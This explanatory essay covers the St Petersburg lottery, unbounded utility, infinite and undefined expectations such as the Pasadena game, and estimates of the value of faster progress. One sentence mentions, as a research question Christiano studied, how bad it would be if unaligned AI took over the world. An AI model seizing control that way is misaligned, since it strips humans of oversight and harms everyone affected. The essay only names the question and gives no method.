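# St Petersburg lotteries and unbounded utility: why expected utility can fail on questions such as the value of faster technological progress

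## What are expected utility, unbounded utility and the St Petersburg lottery?

The St Petersburg lottery is a game in which every prize is finite but the expected value is infinite. The Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli described the first version in 1713. It has been a problem for the theory of rational choice ever since, because the theory implies that a player should pay any price for a ticket that will almost certainly win only a few coins. For two centuries the puzzle was mostly about money. It became a puzzle in ethics when people began to compare possible futures by how many lives they would contain, because that number, unlike a bank's reserves, has no obvious upper limit.

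### Lotteries and utilities

In decision theory, an outcome is anything that might result from a choice, and a lottery (also called a gamble or prospect) is a probability distribution over outcomes. Suppose a woman can travel to a wedding by train or by car. Taking the train is a lottery with an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of missing the ceremony. Driving is a lottery with a 30% chance of arriving on time and a 70% chance of arriving late.

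To choose between them she needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, and utility is the number that records this. Let missing the wedding have utility 0, arriving late 6, and arriving on time 10. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

- train: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- car: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2

So she should take the train. If she flips a fair coin to choose between the train and the car, she faces a mixture, meaning a lottery whose prizes are lotteries. It reduces to one distribution over outcomes (55% on time, 35% late, 10% missed) with an expected utility of 7.6, halfway between the expected utilities of the train and the car.

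In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account of where utilities come from. They started from a person's preferences between lotteries and required only that these be consistent. She can compare any two lotteries. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change her preference between them. And if she ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. This last condition is called continuity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function that is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. The theorem covers lotteries with finite support, which give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes.

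The same conditions let us measure utility. We can assign utility 0 to some ordinary outcome and utility 1 to a good one. If the woman is indifferent between the good outcome for sure and a one-in-a-thousand chance of something better (with the ordinary outcome otherwise), the better outcome has utility 1,000. If for every probability above zero, however small, there is some outcome she would accept at those odds in place of the sure good, then her utilities have no upper limit. Her utility function is then unbounded, although the utility of each outcome is still finite.

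Unbounded utility is easily confused with infinite utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms entail a bounded utility function, but the argument given shows only that no single outcome can have infinite utility, which is a weaker conclusion. A commenter on the online post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* correctly points out that, over a set of lotteries closed under finite mixtures, some preferences satisfy the axioms and correspond only to unbounded utility functions. For example, someone who values every extra coin equally violates none of the axioms if she faces only lotteries with finitely many prizes, but she runs into trouble when she faces one with infinitely many.

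### The game and its early history

A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, she wins 2^n dollars, so $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third. The probability that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2^n. Her expected winnings are therefore

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

and this sum eventually passes any finite number. Yet she wins only $2 half the time and no more than $4 three quarters of the time. She will see a prize above $1,000 about once in 512 games.

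Nicolas Bernoulli's original version of the game used a die. He described it to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in a letter of 9 September 1713, the first in the English collection *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). A player throws until a six appears and receives 1 coin if it comes on the first throw, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Nicolas asked what the player may expect to receive. Montmort replied that there was no difficulty because one had only to sum the series, but he did not sum it, so Nicolas showed him the problem. Let x be the value of the game. With probability 1/6 the player throws a six at once and gets one coin. With probability 5/6 she faces the same game again with every prize doubled, which should be worth 2x. Hence x = (1 + 10x)/6, which gives x = -1/4, an absurd value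 for a game in which the player cannot lose coins. The algebra fails because it assumes that x is finite, and it is not. Nicolas concluded that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, a proposal that still has defenders.

In 1728 Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin. In his version the prizes start at one coin, so they are half as large as those above. He remarked that no sensible person would give 20 coins to play. He thought this was because mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. To put this into numbers, he first supposed that any sum above 2^24 coins (about 17 million) would please him no more than 2^24 coins would. The first 24 prizes then contribute half a coin each, all the later prizes together contribute one coin, and the game is worth 13 coins. He admitted that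 this was not quite right, since 100 million coins do give more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times as much. So he also tried letting pleasure grow as the square root of the winnings. On that assumption the game's expected pleasure is about 1.71 units, the same as from a sure gift of about 2.9 coins.

Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli arrived at a similar idea independently and published it in 1738 in the journal of the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg, which gave the game its name. The paper, translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), opens with a poor man who holds a ticket that will pay either nothing or 20,000 ducats with equal chances. Daniel thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000 and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price, so the same rule could not set the gamble's value for both. He proposed that a small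 gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. Each doubling of a large prize then adds only a fixed amount of utility while its probability halves, so the game's expected utility is finite. Daniel's version of the game (with Cramer's prizes) is worth exactly two ducats to someone who owns nothing, about three to someone who owns ten ducats, about four to someone who owns a hundred and about six to someone who owns a thousand. In the dollar version, where prizes begin at $2, a millionaire with logarithmic utility should pay at most about $20.88, and a person with $1,000 at most $10.95.

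These prices are believable, and the idea behind them, that an extra coin matters less the more coins one has, became a foundation of economics. But Nicolas wrote to Daniel in 1732 that the theory, though most ingenious, did not solve his problem. He had asked what price would make the game fair between two players, not how much pleasure either would take in the money. A more damaging objection came two centuries later.

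### Prizes that grow faster

Logarithmic utility gives this game a finite expected utility because the utility of the prizes grows too slowly to offset their falling probabilities. In a paper published in 1934, the Austrian mathematician Karl Menger observed that the problem returns if the prizes grow fast enough. The simplest example, from another version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, replaces the prize of 2^n dollars with 10 raised to the power 2^n, and measures utility by the base-10 logarithm of the prize.

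| First heads on toss | Probability | Original prize | Probability × utility | Faster prize | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | 0.15 | $100 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | 0.15 | $10,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | 0.11 | $100 million | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | 0.08 | $10 million billion | 1 |

The entries for the original prizes shrink and add up to about 0.6, which is the utility of $4. The entries for the faster-growing prizes are all 1, so their sum is again infinite.

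Every unbounded utility function, not just the logarithm, has its own St Petersburg lottery, however quickly it flattens. Because the function has no ceiling, some outcome has a utility of at least 2, another of at least 4, another of at least 8, and so on. If those outcomes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, every term in the expected utility sum is at least 1, so the sum is infinite. If utility has a ceiling, the construction fails because the required utilities eventually exceed it.

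Economists long treated this as settled, but Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, claimed that Menger had made a mathematical mistake by leaving the ticket price out of his equations. Menger's own game pays a player with wealth W the amount W × e^(2^n) − W if heads first comes up on toss n. Even the worst result, heads on the first toss, pays more than six times what the player owns. The omission matters because a player who borrowed enough to pay about 7.4 times her wealth for a ticket would have nothing left after heads on the first toss, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. There is therefore a limit to what she should pay.

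Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, accepted this point but replied that Menger had never claimed otherwise. One can ask how large a sure gift would leave a player as well off as playing the game for free, instead of asking what she would pay to play. No finite gift is large enough. This seems to me a complete defence of Menger's result. It is also the version that carries over to ethics, where the options are different possible futures and nobody is paying out of limited wealth.

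Peters's alternative, which ranks gambles by the long-run growth rate of a player's wealth, also fails because the future happens only once, so there is no long run of bets to average over.

### The finite bank

A more practical reply is that nobody could honour the promise. Daniel Bernoulli suggested this in 1731, before he published his theory, when he wrote that one has to know how much the other player can pay. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote in 1983 that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

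Limiting the bank's money sharply lowers the game's value. A bank with a little over $1 billion can cover 30 doublings, since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. If play stops there, the game has 30 terms of $1 each and is worth $30. With a bank of just over $1 million, it is worth $20. Even if the bank had the whole world's output for 2020, about $84 trillion, the game would be worth only $46. The infinite value came entirely from prizes that no bank could pay, which is a good answer to the puzzle when the ticket comes from a real casino.

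Nicolas had already rejected this reply in 1730. He asked Daniel how much someone obliged to play as the bank should pay to get out of the game. Modern writers add that the prizes need not be money. The economist Robert Aumann suggested religious or aesthetic experiences, which a bank would not have to fund. The reply also works only for someone who is certain that the bank's funds are limited. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson pointed out that if a player gives any chance, however small, to the bank keeping its promise, the expected value is still infinite.

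Population differs from money on that last point. Nobody can count the people who might ever live the way an auditor counts a bank's assets, because the number depends on how long civilisation lasts, how far it spreads, and what physics permits. There may well be a maximum, but the finite-bank reply requires certainty that there is one, and thinking it very likely isn't enough.

Even knowing the maximum prize would help less than the dollar figures suggest. Those figures stay small because the coin is fair, so each doubling of the prize halves its probability and adds only one dollar to the expected value. The encyclopedia entry also describes a "Moscow game" with the same prizes but a coin that lands heads only 40% of the time. With this coin, the game is worth about $150 if the bank has $1 million, about $950 if it has $1 billion, and more than $17,000 if it has as much as world output.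 Nearly all of the value comes from prizes close to the maximum, wherever that is. Nobody knows which of these coins, if either, resembles the odds on very large futures.

### From money to people

Total utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another if the welfare of everyone who ever lives adds up to more. If all lives are equally happy, value is proportional to population. Daniel Bernoulli's curve doesn't apply here. An extra ducat means less to a rich man because he has already met his more urgent needs, but a happy life is worth just as much to the person living it when a trillion others are happy too. So if populations can be of any size, this utility function is unbounded, and a St Petersburg lottery for it is easy to construct: a 1/2 chance of 2 trillion lives, a 1/4 chance of 4 trillion, a 1/8 chance of 8 trillion, and so on.

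Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, ran into the problem while trying to answer two practical questions: "How valuable is it to accelerate technological progress?" and "How bad is it if unaligned AI takes over the world?" He reported that, with utility roughly linear in population, he could find no common-sense adjustment that gave him coherent answers. Both answers depend on how an action shifts the probabilities of futures of very different sizes, which is the kind of problem expected utility is meant to handle. If it can't, we have to give up at least one of these: the belief that futures of any size are possible, the weight we give to tiny probabilities, the practice of ranking options by their expected utility, or the view that twice as many happy lives are always twice as good.

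## What goes wrong when an expected utility is infinite or undefined?

Expected utility ranks options by comparing numbers, so it fails when an option's expected utility is not a finite number. The sum of probability times utility may grow past every finite number, as in the St Petersburg lottery. Or the sum may include gains and losses whose total depends on the order in which we add them, which leaves the option with no expected utility. An infinite expected utility still places the lottery above every option of finite value. But once one option has infinite expected utility, nearly all of them do, and expected utility can't rank them against each other.

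### Ties between infinite options

Suppose the prizes in the St Petersburg lottery are 2, 4, 8, … units of utility, where one unit is a trillion happy lives. A government must choose between two policies. One gives humanity a 99% chance of playing this lottery and a 1% chance of extinction, which has utility 0. The other gives a 1% chance of playing and a 99% chance of extinction. The expected utilities are 0.99 × ∞ and 0.01 × ∞. Both are infinite, so expected utility theory treats the policies as equally good. This remains true if we replace extinction with a billion years of torture, because the torture has a finite negative utility, and subtracting a finite number from infinity leaves infinity.

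Improving the prizes doesn't change the expected utility either. In the philosopher Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the player wins one unit more than in the St Petersburg game, whichever toss gives the first heads. Yet the expected utility is ∞ + 1, which is still ∞. The player could choose Petrograd because it pays more in every case, but that reasoning fails if Petrograd is changed to pay one unit less than St Petersburg when the first heads comes on toss 100, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^30. Petrograd is then no longer better in every case, although it is still obviously the game to choose.

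### How the infinity spreads

Hájek and Smithson's objection to the finite-bank reply applies to ordinary actions too. If an action has probability p of leading to a St Petersburg lottery, its expected utility is

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (the average utility of everything else that might happen) = ∞

for any p above zero, whether it is 1/2 or 10^-30. They call the paradox contagious for this reason.

A woman is deciding whether to post a letter or burn it. Either act changes who does what tomorrow, and so might eventually change how civilisation turns out. If she gives each act any chance, however small, of leading to a St Petersburg lottery over futures, both have infinite expected utility and expected utility theory ranks them equally. Suppose instead she is certain that burning the letter can't lead to such a lottery, while posting it has a one in 10^30 chance of doing so. Then posting it is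 infinitely better, even if burning it were sure to cure every disease. Her choice depends entirely on whether a probability is tiny or exactly zero, and she has no way to find out which it is.

It is natural to reply that the remote possibilities are the same for both acts, so she can cancel them and compare what is left. That is how people ignore distant galaxies when choosing where to have lunch. But she can't cancel the two totals by subtraction, because ∞ − ∞ has no value. She would have to subtract before adding up: go through the possible circumstances one by one, find the difference between the two acts in each, and average the differences. For Petrograd against St Petersburg, the difference is one unit in every case, so the average is 1, as it should be. (Colyvan proposed a rule of this kind, one of several that try to rank such lotteries.)

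The method requires pairing each outcome of one act with an outcome of the other. The pairing is obvious when both games use the same coin. But when an act changes the far future, there may be no obvious pairing, and different pairings can give different rankings.

### Double the prizes, halve the chance

If you double a finite prize and halve its probability, its expected utility stays the same. A 50% chance of 100 units and a 25% chance of 200 units both have an expected utility of 50.

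A variant of the St Petersburg lottery doubles every prize, to 4, 8, 16 and so on, but gives the player only a 1/2 chance of playing. She gets nothing with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on.

| Prize | Probability in the original lottery | Probability with doubled prizes and a half chance of playing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
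| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| … | … | … |

This is the original lottery with its smallest prize removed. If we pair the outcomes row by row, the player has lost a 1/2 chance of 2 units and gained nothing, so the new lottery is worse by 1 unit. But we can also pair each original prize of x with the half chance of 2x that replaced it. These are equally good, so every difference is 0, and the same probabilities and prizes now give an average difference of 0.

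If the exchange were neutral, she should be willing to repeat it. After ten rounds she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of playing for prizes 1,024 times as large. That is the original lottery without its ten smallest prizes, and it pays nothing about 99.9% of the time. Yet no single exchange looked like a loss when she compared each prize with its replacement. Christiano's impossibility proofs use the same rearrangement.

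Being indifferent between tickets with identical odds can lead to a sure loss. Let X be the prize in an ordinary St Petersburg game, and toss a separate fair coin to decide what two other tickets, Y and Z, pay. On heads, Y pays 2 and Z pays twice X. On tails, Y pays twice X and Z pays 2. Each ticket on its own pays 2 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time, 8 an eighth of the time and so on, so each is an ordinary St Petersburg ticket. But Y and Z together always pay 2X + 2, which is 2 units more than two tickets that each pay X. Someone who is indifferent between any two St Petersburg tickets would be willing to swap Y for X, then Z for X, and would end up 2 units poorer however the coins landed.

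In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane extend the statistician Bruno de Finetti's theory of coherence, which rules out valuations that add up to a sure loss, to quantities without an upper limit. They prove that for gambles like St Petersburg, coherence is incompatible with indifference between gambles that have the same distribution. This is awkward for standard expected utility theory, which takes preferences to be between lotteries and so assumes that only the probabilities and prizes matter.

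The same instability can lead a person to waste money. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes a woman called Lin, who values each extra dollar equally and owns a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to the same kind of game, played with a different coin, plus $100. The trip to make the swap costs $50, less than the $100 on offer, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that his game is already over and his ticket is worth $16. Her own game is still unresolved, and she values it above any finite sum, so she refuses to give it up for $116 and goes home $50 poorer.

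She would have refused his ticket even if it had turned out to be worth $16 million, because any result is finite and the expected value of her own ticket is infinite. So she could have known before she left that she would pay the fare and come back with the ticket she started with. Her ticket looks better in every case if she imagines learning his result first, but his looks better in every case if she imagines learning her own result first.

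### Would larger number systems help?

The ties arise because ∞ stays the same when we add 1 to it or halve it. Some number systems avoid this. The hyperreal numbers, for example, include all the ordinary numbers together with infinitely large ones, and these obey the usual rules of arithmetic. If H is an infinitely large hyperreal number, H + 1 is larger than H, and 0.99H is much larger than 0.01H. If the St Petersburg lottery were worth H, then Petrograd would be worth H + 1, and a 99% chance of the St Petersburg lottery would be worth more than a 1% chance of it.

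But the pairing example shows that the lottery can't be worth H. The doubled lottery should be worth 2H, so a half chance of it should be worth H. As we saw, this half chance is the original lottery without its smallest prize. That prize contributed 1/2 × 2 = 1, so what remains should be worth H − 1. This gives H = H − 1, which is false for every hyperreal number. Ordinary infinity avoids the contradiction because ∞ = ∞ − 1, but that property also makes infinite options tie. A defender of hyperreal utilities would have to either say that one lottery can have two values, depending on how we describe it, or give up one of the ordinary steps in the calculation.

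Russell and Isaacs give a more general argument, covering any kind of utility, that no sure outcome is exactly as good as the St Petersburg lottery. If a sure outcome is no better than some finite prize, it is worse than the lottery, because even a version of the lottery cut off after enough tosses is better than that prize. If it is better than every finite prize, it is better than the lottery, because the lottery gives only finite prizes.

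No outcome we could add to the list would have the same value as the St Petersburg lottery. By contrast, a gamble that pays a dollar if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar to Lin, and although no mint makes a coin of that value, one could. The argument assumes that any two options are comparable, which someone could deny.

Infinite numbers may still be useful for comparing infinitely good outcomes, such as one endless happy life with two. But the difficulty with the St Petersburg lottery comes from combining outcomes that are each finitely good.

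### The Pasadena game

When a game has losses as well as gains, its expected utility may be undefined. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek (2004) introduced an example, the Pasadena game, in *Vexing expectations*. A player again tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, she wins 2^n/n units of utility if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
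|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +2.67 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +6.4 | +1/5 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −10.67 | −1/6 |

Her expected utility is therefore 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …, which settles down to the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A modest price for the game seems to follow. But now add the same terms in a different order, taking two losses after each gain:

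1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Subtracting the first loss in each group from the gain before it turns this into 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is exactly half the original series. The total is now about 0.35, although every original term is still included exactly once.

We can reach any other total in the same way. To get 2, we add gains until the running total passes 2, which takes the first eight (1 + 1/3 + … + 1/15 is about 2.02). Then we subtract the first loss, which brings the total down to 1.52, and add more gains until it passes 2 again, which takes thirteen. We repeat these steps for ever. There is always another loss to subtract, and the remaining gains can always bring the total back above 2 because 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … is infinite. The terms keep shrinking, so the total gets closer and closer to 2. The same method works for −50 or 345.68, and with slightly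 different instructions the total goes to plus or minus infinity. Bernhard Riemann proved that this is possible for every series that converges but would grow without limit if all its terms were made positive.

Absolute convergence rules this out. A series converges absolutely if its terms have a finite sum when we count every loss as a gain of the same size. Its total is then the same whatever order we add the terms in. The Pasadena series does not converge absolutely, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite.

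We can check whether a lottery has an expected utility by adding up its expected gains and expected losses separately. If both are finite, the expected utility is the gains minus the losses. If only the gains are infinite, as in the St Petersburg lottery, the expected utility is infinite. If only the losses are infinite, it is minus infinity. If both are infinite, the expected utility is undefined, because ∞ − ∞ has no definite value. Hyperreal numbers don't solve this problem, because even if we add the first H terms, where H is an infinite hyperreal whole number, we still have to choose which terms come first.

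### Is there a right order?

Nover and Hájek argue that the coin doesn't settle the order in which to add the terms of the expected utility, even though toss 1 comes before toss 2. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, someone writes the payoff for each possible result on its own card, drops the stack and picks the cards up in a different order. The rules on the cards are unchanged, so the game is too, but adding the terms in the new order may give a different sum. We could also replace the coin with a dart that lands somewhere on a line, and pay the first prize if it hits the first half, the second if it hits the next quarter, and so on. The probabilities would be the same, but there would be no sequence of tosses to supply an order.

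*Putting Expectations in Order* (published online in 2022) argues instead that decision theory is right to be sensitive to the order in which outcomes are listed. On this view, the theory gives several conflicting verdicts on the Pasadena game, rather than none. That may be reasonable for a coin game, where the outcomes have an obvious order in time. It helps much less with possible futures, which don't come in a sequence. We could list them by population, date of extinction or total happiness, and we have no reason to think that the value of a policy depends on which order we choose.

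Even with restrictions on the order of the payoffs, standard theory can fail to give an answer. The same paper's example is the Alternating St Petersburg Game, in which a player alternately wins and loses the usual St Petersburg prizes. The terms of the expected utility are then +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, and the running total switches between 1 and 0 for ever.

This problem arises when a large future could be good or bad. Suppose civilisation has a 99% chance of a St Petersburg lottery over the number of happy lives and a 1% chance of the same lottery over equally miserable ones. The expected gains and losses are both infinite, so the prospect has no expected utility. If we swap the two probabilities, the new prospect has no expected utility either, so we can't use expected utility to show that the first is better.

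The usual requirements of consistency do not settle what such games are worth either. Nover and Hájek also described the Altadena game, which pays one unit more than Pasadena in every case and is therefore clearly better. But Hájek and Nover (2008) report in *Complex Expectations* that the mathematician Terrence Fine showed someone can give Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg any finite values she likes, and even value Pasadena above the other two, without violating the standard axioms. In an earlier paper, *Perplexing expectations*, they had suggested that further axioms about preference might fix the value.

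Colyvan accepted that the Pasadena game has no expected utility. But this lack of a defined value spreads to any option that might lead to the game, just as infinite expected utility does. Hájek and Smithson give the example of someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food for dinner. If she thinks there is even a tiny chance that either meal will lead to a Pasadena game, that meal's expected utility is undefined, and the theory can't tell her what to eat.

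## How is the value of faster progress estimated when all the numbers are finite?

If we know how large the future could be, we can estimate the value of faster progress by adding up the value of the future with the extra speed and subtracting its value without it. Many such estimates cover only a few generations. In *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (2022), Tom Davidson estimated for the funder Open Philanthropy how much good an extra $20 billion of research would do. In his simplest version, the world spends $2 trillion a year on research and gets 1% productivity growth, so another $20 billion leaves 8 billion people with incomes 0.01% higher. Like Daniel Bernoulli, Davidson takes utility to be the logarithm of income, so over 50 years this is worth about as much as raising 400 million people's incomes by 10% for one year. Various corrections, such as giving research only part of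 the credit for growth, reduce the figure to 180 million people. Giving the same money to people who live on $500 a year would raise 400 million people's incomes by 10% for one year, so by this estimate cash does more than twice as much good.

Most of the benefit in Davidson's model comes within a century, and he leaves out any effect on the risk of a global catastrophe. Someone who also cares about people living millions of years from now has to consider three effects of faster progress. Good things arrive earlier, so they reach people who would otherwise have died before they came. Civilisation may achieve more before some fixed end date. Faster progress may also raise or lower the chance that civilisation survives.

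### The cost of delay

*Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, estimates how many potential lives are lost if space settlement is delayed. It assumes that civilisation eventually settles the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, and that this has about 10^13 stars. If each star can support 10^10 people, there is room for 10^23 people at a time. With lifetimes of about a century, each year of delay then means about 10^21 fewer lives, and each second means more than ten trillion fewer. The estimate is much larger if future people are minds running on computers. A star could power about 10^42 operations a second and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so the supercluster would have room for 10^38 minds, and a year's delay would mean about 10^36 fewer lives.

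In this calculation, delay means that fewer people ever live, because the stars burn out whether or not anyone uses their energy. Nobody can change when that happens, so a civilization that reaches its full size a year sooner spends an extra year at that size. This seems to imply that a utilitarian should do everything possible to speed up progress.

Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, that raising the chance of ever settling space matters more than settling it sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a full-size civilisation would last for one billion, a year's delay loses only a billionth of the total value, so raising the probability of reaching that size by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay. A policy that postpones settlement by a century is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of ever settling by more than one in 10 million.

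Improving safety is also better than speeding up progress if the future is much shorter. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers a future of a million years, which is a typical lifespan for a species. Reaching every stage of that future one year sooner is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of surviving its near-term dangers. Ord thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve, since advancing everything by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

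The ranking depends on counting people who do not yet exist. Bostrom also considered someone who cares mainly about people alive today. This person also wants to avoid extinction, but would not automatically put safety ahead of speed. They have a strong reason to hurry, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives will never benefit from it.

### Does the end date move?

Bostrom's deadline is set by the stars and doesn't depend on what we do. But if civilisation destroys itself, faster progress may bring that end sooner. Christiano (2013), in *How useful is “Progress”?*, argued that speeding everything up changes when we reach an outcome but not which outcome we reach.

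Christiano has since explained why the good record of past progress doesn't settle how valuable faster progress is. Better technology improves life at the time and leads to better technology later, which is enough to explain why people have gained from it so far. But technology can't keep improving for ever, so our distant descendants will probably live at about the same level whether or not we hurry. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant, and afterwards the same things would have happened a hundred years earlier. Almost everything that could permanently ruin the future is of our own making, so faster progress brings forward the dangers as well as the means of dealing with them. He concluded that the order in which different kinds of progress come matters much more than the overall speed.

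His point about levelling off is compatible with faster progress being valuable. An extra year with 10^23 people alive would be worth a great deal, even if it is a tiny share of the total. Whether we get that extra year depends on how humanity ends, which is the subject of Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024).

Suppose humanity now produces 1 unit of value a year and will produce 10 units in its final year. If we advance everything by one year, the world jumps straight to where it would have been in twelve months. We lose the skipped year, worth 1 unit, and all the later years happen sooner. If the end date is fixed, say by an asteroid impact, there is now room for one more year at the final level, worth about 10 units, so the net gain is about 9. But if humanity will end when somebody invents a cheap weapon that can kill everyone, that invention also comes a year sooner. Nothing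 replaces the skipped year, so the net loss is 1 unit.

In general, if v₀ is the value humanity produces per year now, v₁ is the value per year at the end, and we advance progress by a short time d, the change in total value is approximately

- (v₁ − v₀) × d if the end date is fixed
- −v₀ × d if the end date moves with progress

Neither formula includes the length of the future or what happens between its start and end. If faster progress also brings the end date forward, it reduces total welfare however steeply life improves along the way, as long as life today is worth living. Ord thinks economists overlooked this because their models usually let progress continue forever, so every year can have the next year's level of welfare without the years ever running out. The models also often give less weight to later welfare. That would make it good to have benefits sooner even if the total were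 smaller, but Ord doubts that many advocates of progress want to base their case on impatience.

The value of permanently faster progress also depends on whether civilisation's end date moves. If civilisation goes through every stage 1% faster and its end comes earlier too, it has about 1% less time at each stage. If the end date is fixed, it spends the saved time at the final level, which is a gain if that level is above average. But a change that looks like a permanent speed-up may only be an early start. Agriculture began independently in at least five parts of the world, so if the first farmers had never tried it, others would have.

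Ord does not claim that progress is bad, and he offers a way to defend it. The defence requires knowing only how likely a fixed end date is, not how humanity will end. If that probability is p, the expected gain in the example is 10p − 1, which is positive when p is above 10%. This is a good reply if the final years are so much better than the present. But the threshold is very sensitive to the size of the future. If the final year had Bostrom's 10^23 people, the threshold would fall below one in 10 trillion. The estimate would then rest on a probability that nobody knows how to judge.

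### Does growth level off?

Bostrom and Christiano both expect growth to level off, at least compared with the length of the future. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assumptions about the far future and cause priority*, tests how much depends on this assumption. Its characters have 0.1% of the world's annual output to spend. They agree that there is a 10% chance of extinction in exactly 100 years and no such risk at any other time, and that life must end in 100 billion years. They can either raise the value of the world by 1% immediately or cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9%.

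Alice thinks value will grow at a steady rate until the end. A 1% increase in value today would then make every later moment 1% better, so the whole future would be worth 1% more. Cutting the risk raises the chance of having that future from 90% to 90.1%, which adds about 0.11% to its expected value. On Alice's assumptions, growth adds about nine times as much expected value as cutting the risk, so she chooses growth.

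Bob thinks we'll soon discover every useful technology and the best way to arrange matter, after which value will stay roughly constant. If value is growing at 2% a year, a 1% boost then only brings the plateau forward by about six months, and six extra months at the plateau are almost nothing out of 100 billion years.

| | Gain from the 1% boost | Gain from cutting extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
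| Steady growth (Alice) | 1% | 0.11% |
| Growth soon levels off (Bob) | 0.0000000005% | 0.11% |

For Bob, cutting the risk is about 200 million times as good as the boost. Bob's plateau isn't quite flat, because civilisation can keep spreading through space. But it can't spread faster than light, so the volume it occupies can grow no faster than the cube of time. If value grew that way, the boost would be worth about four times as much, and Bob would still choose to cut the risk.

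One reason to doubt Alice's view is that, at only 1% a year, value would multiply by more than the number of atoms on Earth (about 10^50) in less than 12,000 years. The post defends her view on the grounds that those atoms can form at least 2^(10^50) patterns, far too many for anyone to explore in 100 billion years, so there might always be much better ones left to find. But a large number of patterns doesn't imply a large range of value, and the post acknowledges that how quickly value would rise as we searched is unknown. Steady growth is even harder to explain if value is linear in population, because people need matter and energy, and the supply of both grows no faster than the volume we can reach.

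Clara, the third character, gives each view a 50% chance. The boost gains 1% of Alice's future and almost none of Bob's, while cutting the risk gains 0.11% of both. She should choose the boost only if Bob's future is worth less than eight times as much as Alice's. She sides with Bob because she thinks his future, which he expects to begin with a burst of very rapid growth, is worth far more than that.

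Then Alice changes her prediction to say only that growth will never fall below 3% a year. Whatever Bob predicts, she can agree with him until his growth rate drops below 3%, and from then on predict growth of at least 3%. Her future is now much larger than his, so Clara has to switch sides. The post objects that Clara is simply following the most optimistic model. It suggests dividing the money in proportion to her confidence in each model, partly because a charity that completely changes direction whenever opinion shifts will waste a lot of effort.

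Clara's arithmetic is correct. Growth of 3% a year for 100 billion years multiplies value by a number with more than a billion digits, so Alice's view would determine Clara's estimate even if she gave it a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right.

### Can faster growth improve the chance of survival?

Alice's boost doesn't change the chance of extinction. Real progress probably does, and this could easily matter more than everything else. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is below one in 870,000 a year. Suppose faster progress lets us eliminate that risk one year sooner. In a future of a billion years, this could be worth as much as 1,150 years at full size, compared with the single year we'd gain by reaching full size a year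 earlier. But if the faster progress also raised the chance of a man-made catastrophe by one in 870,000, the gain would disappear.

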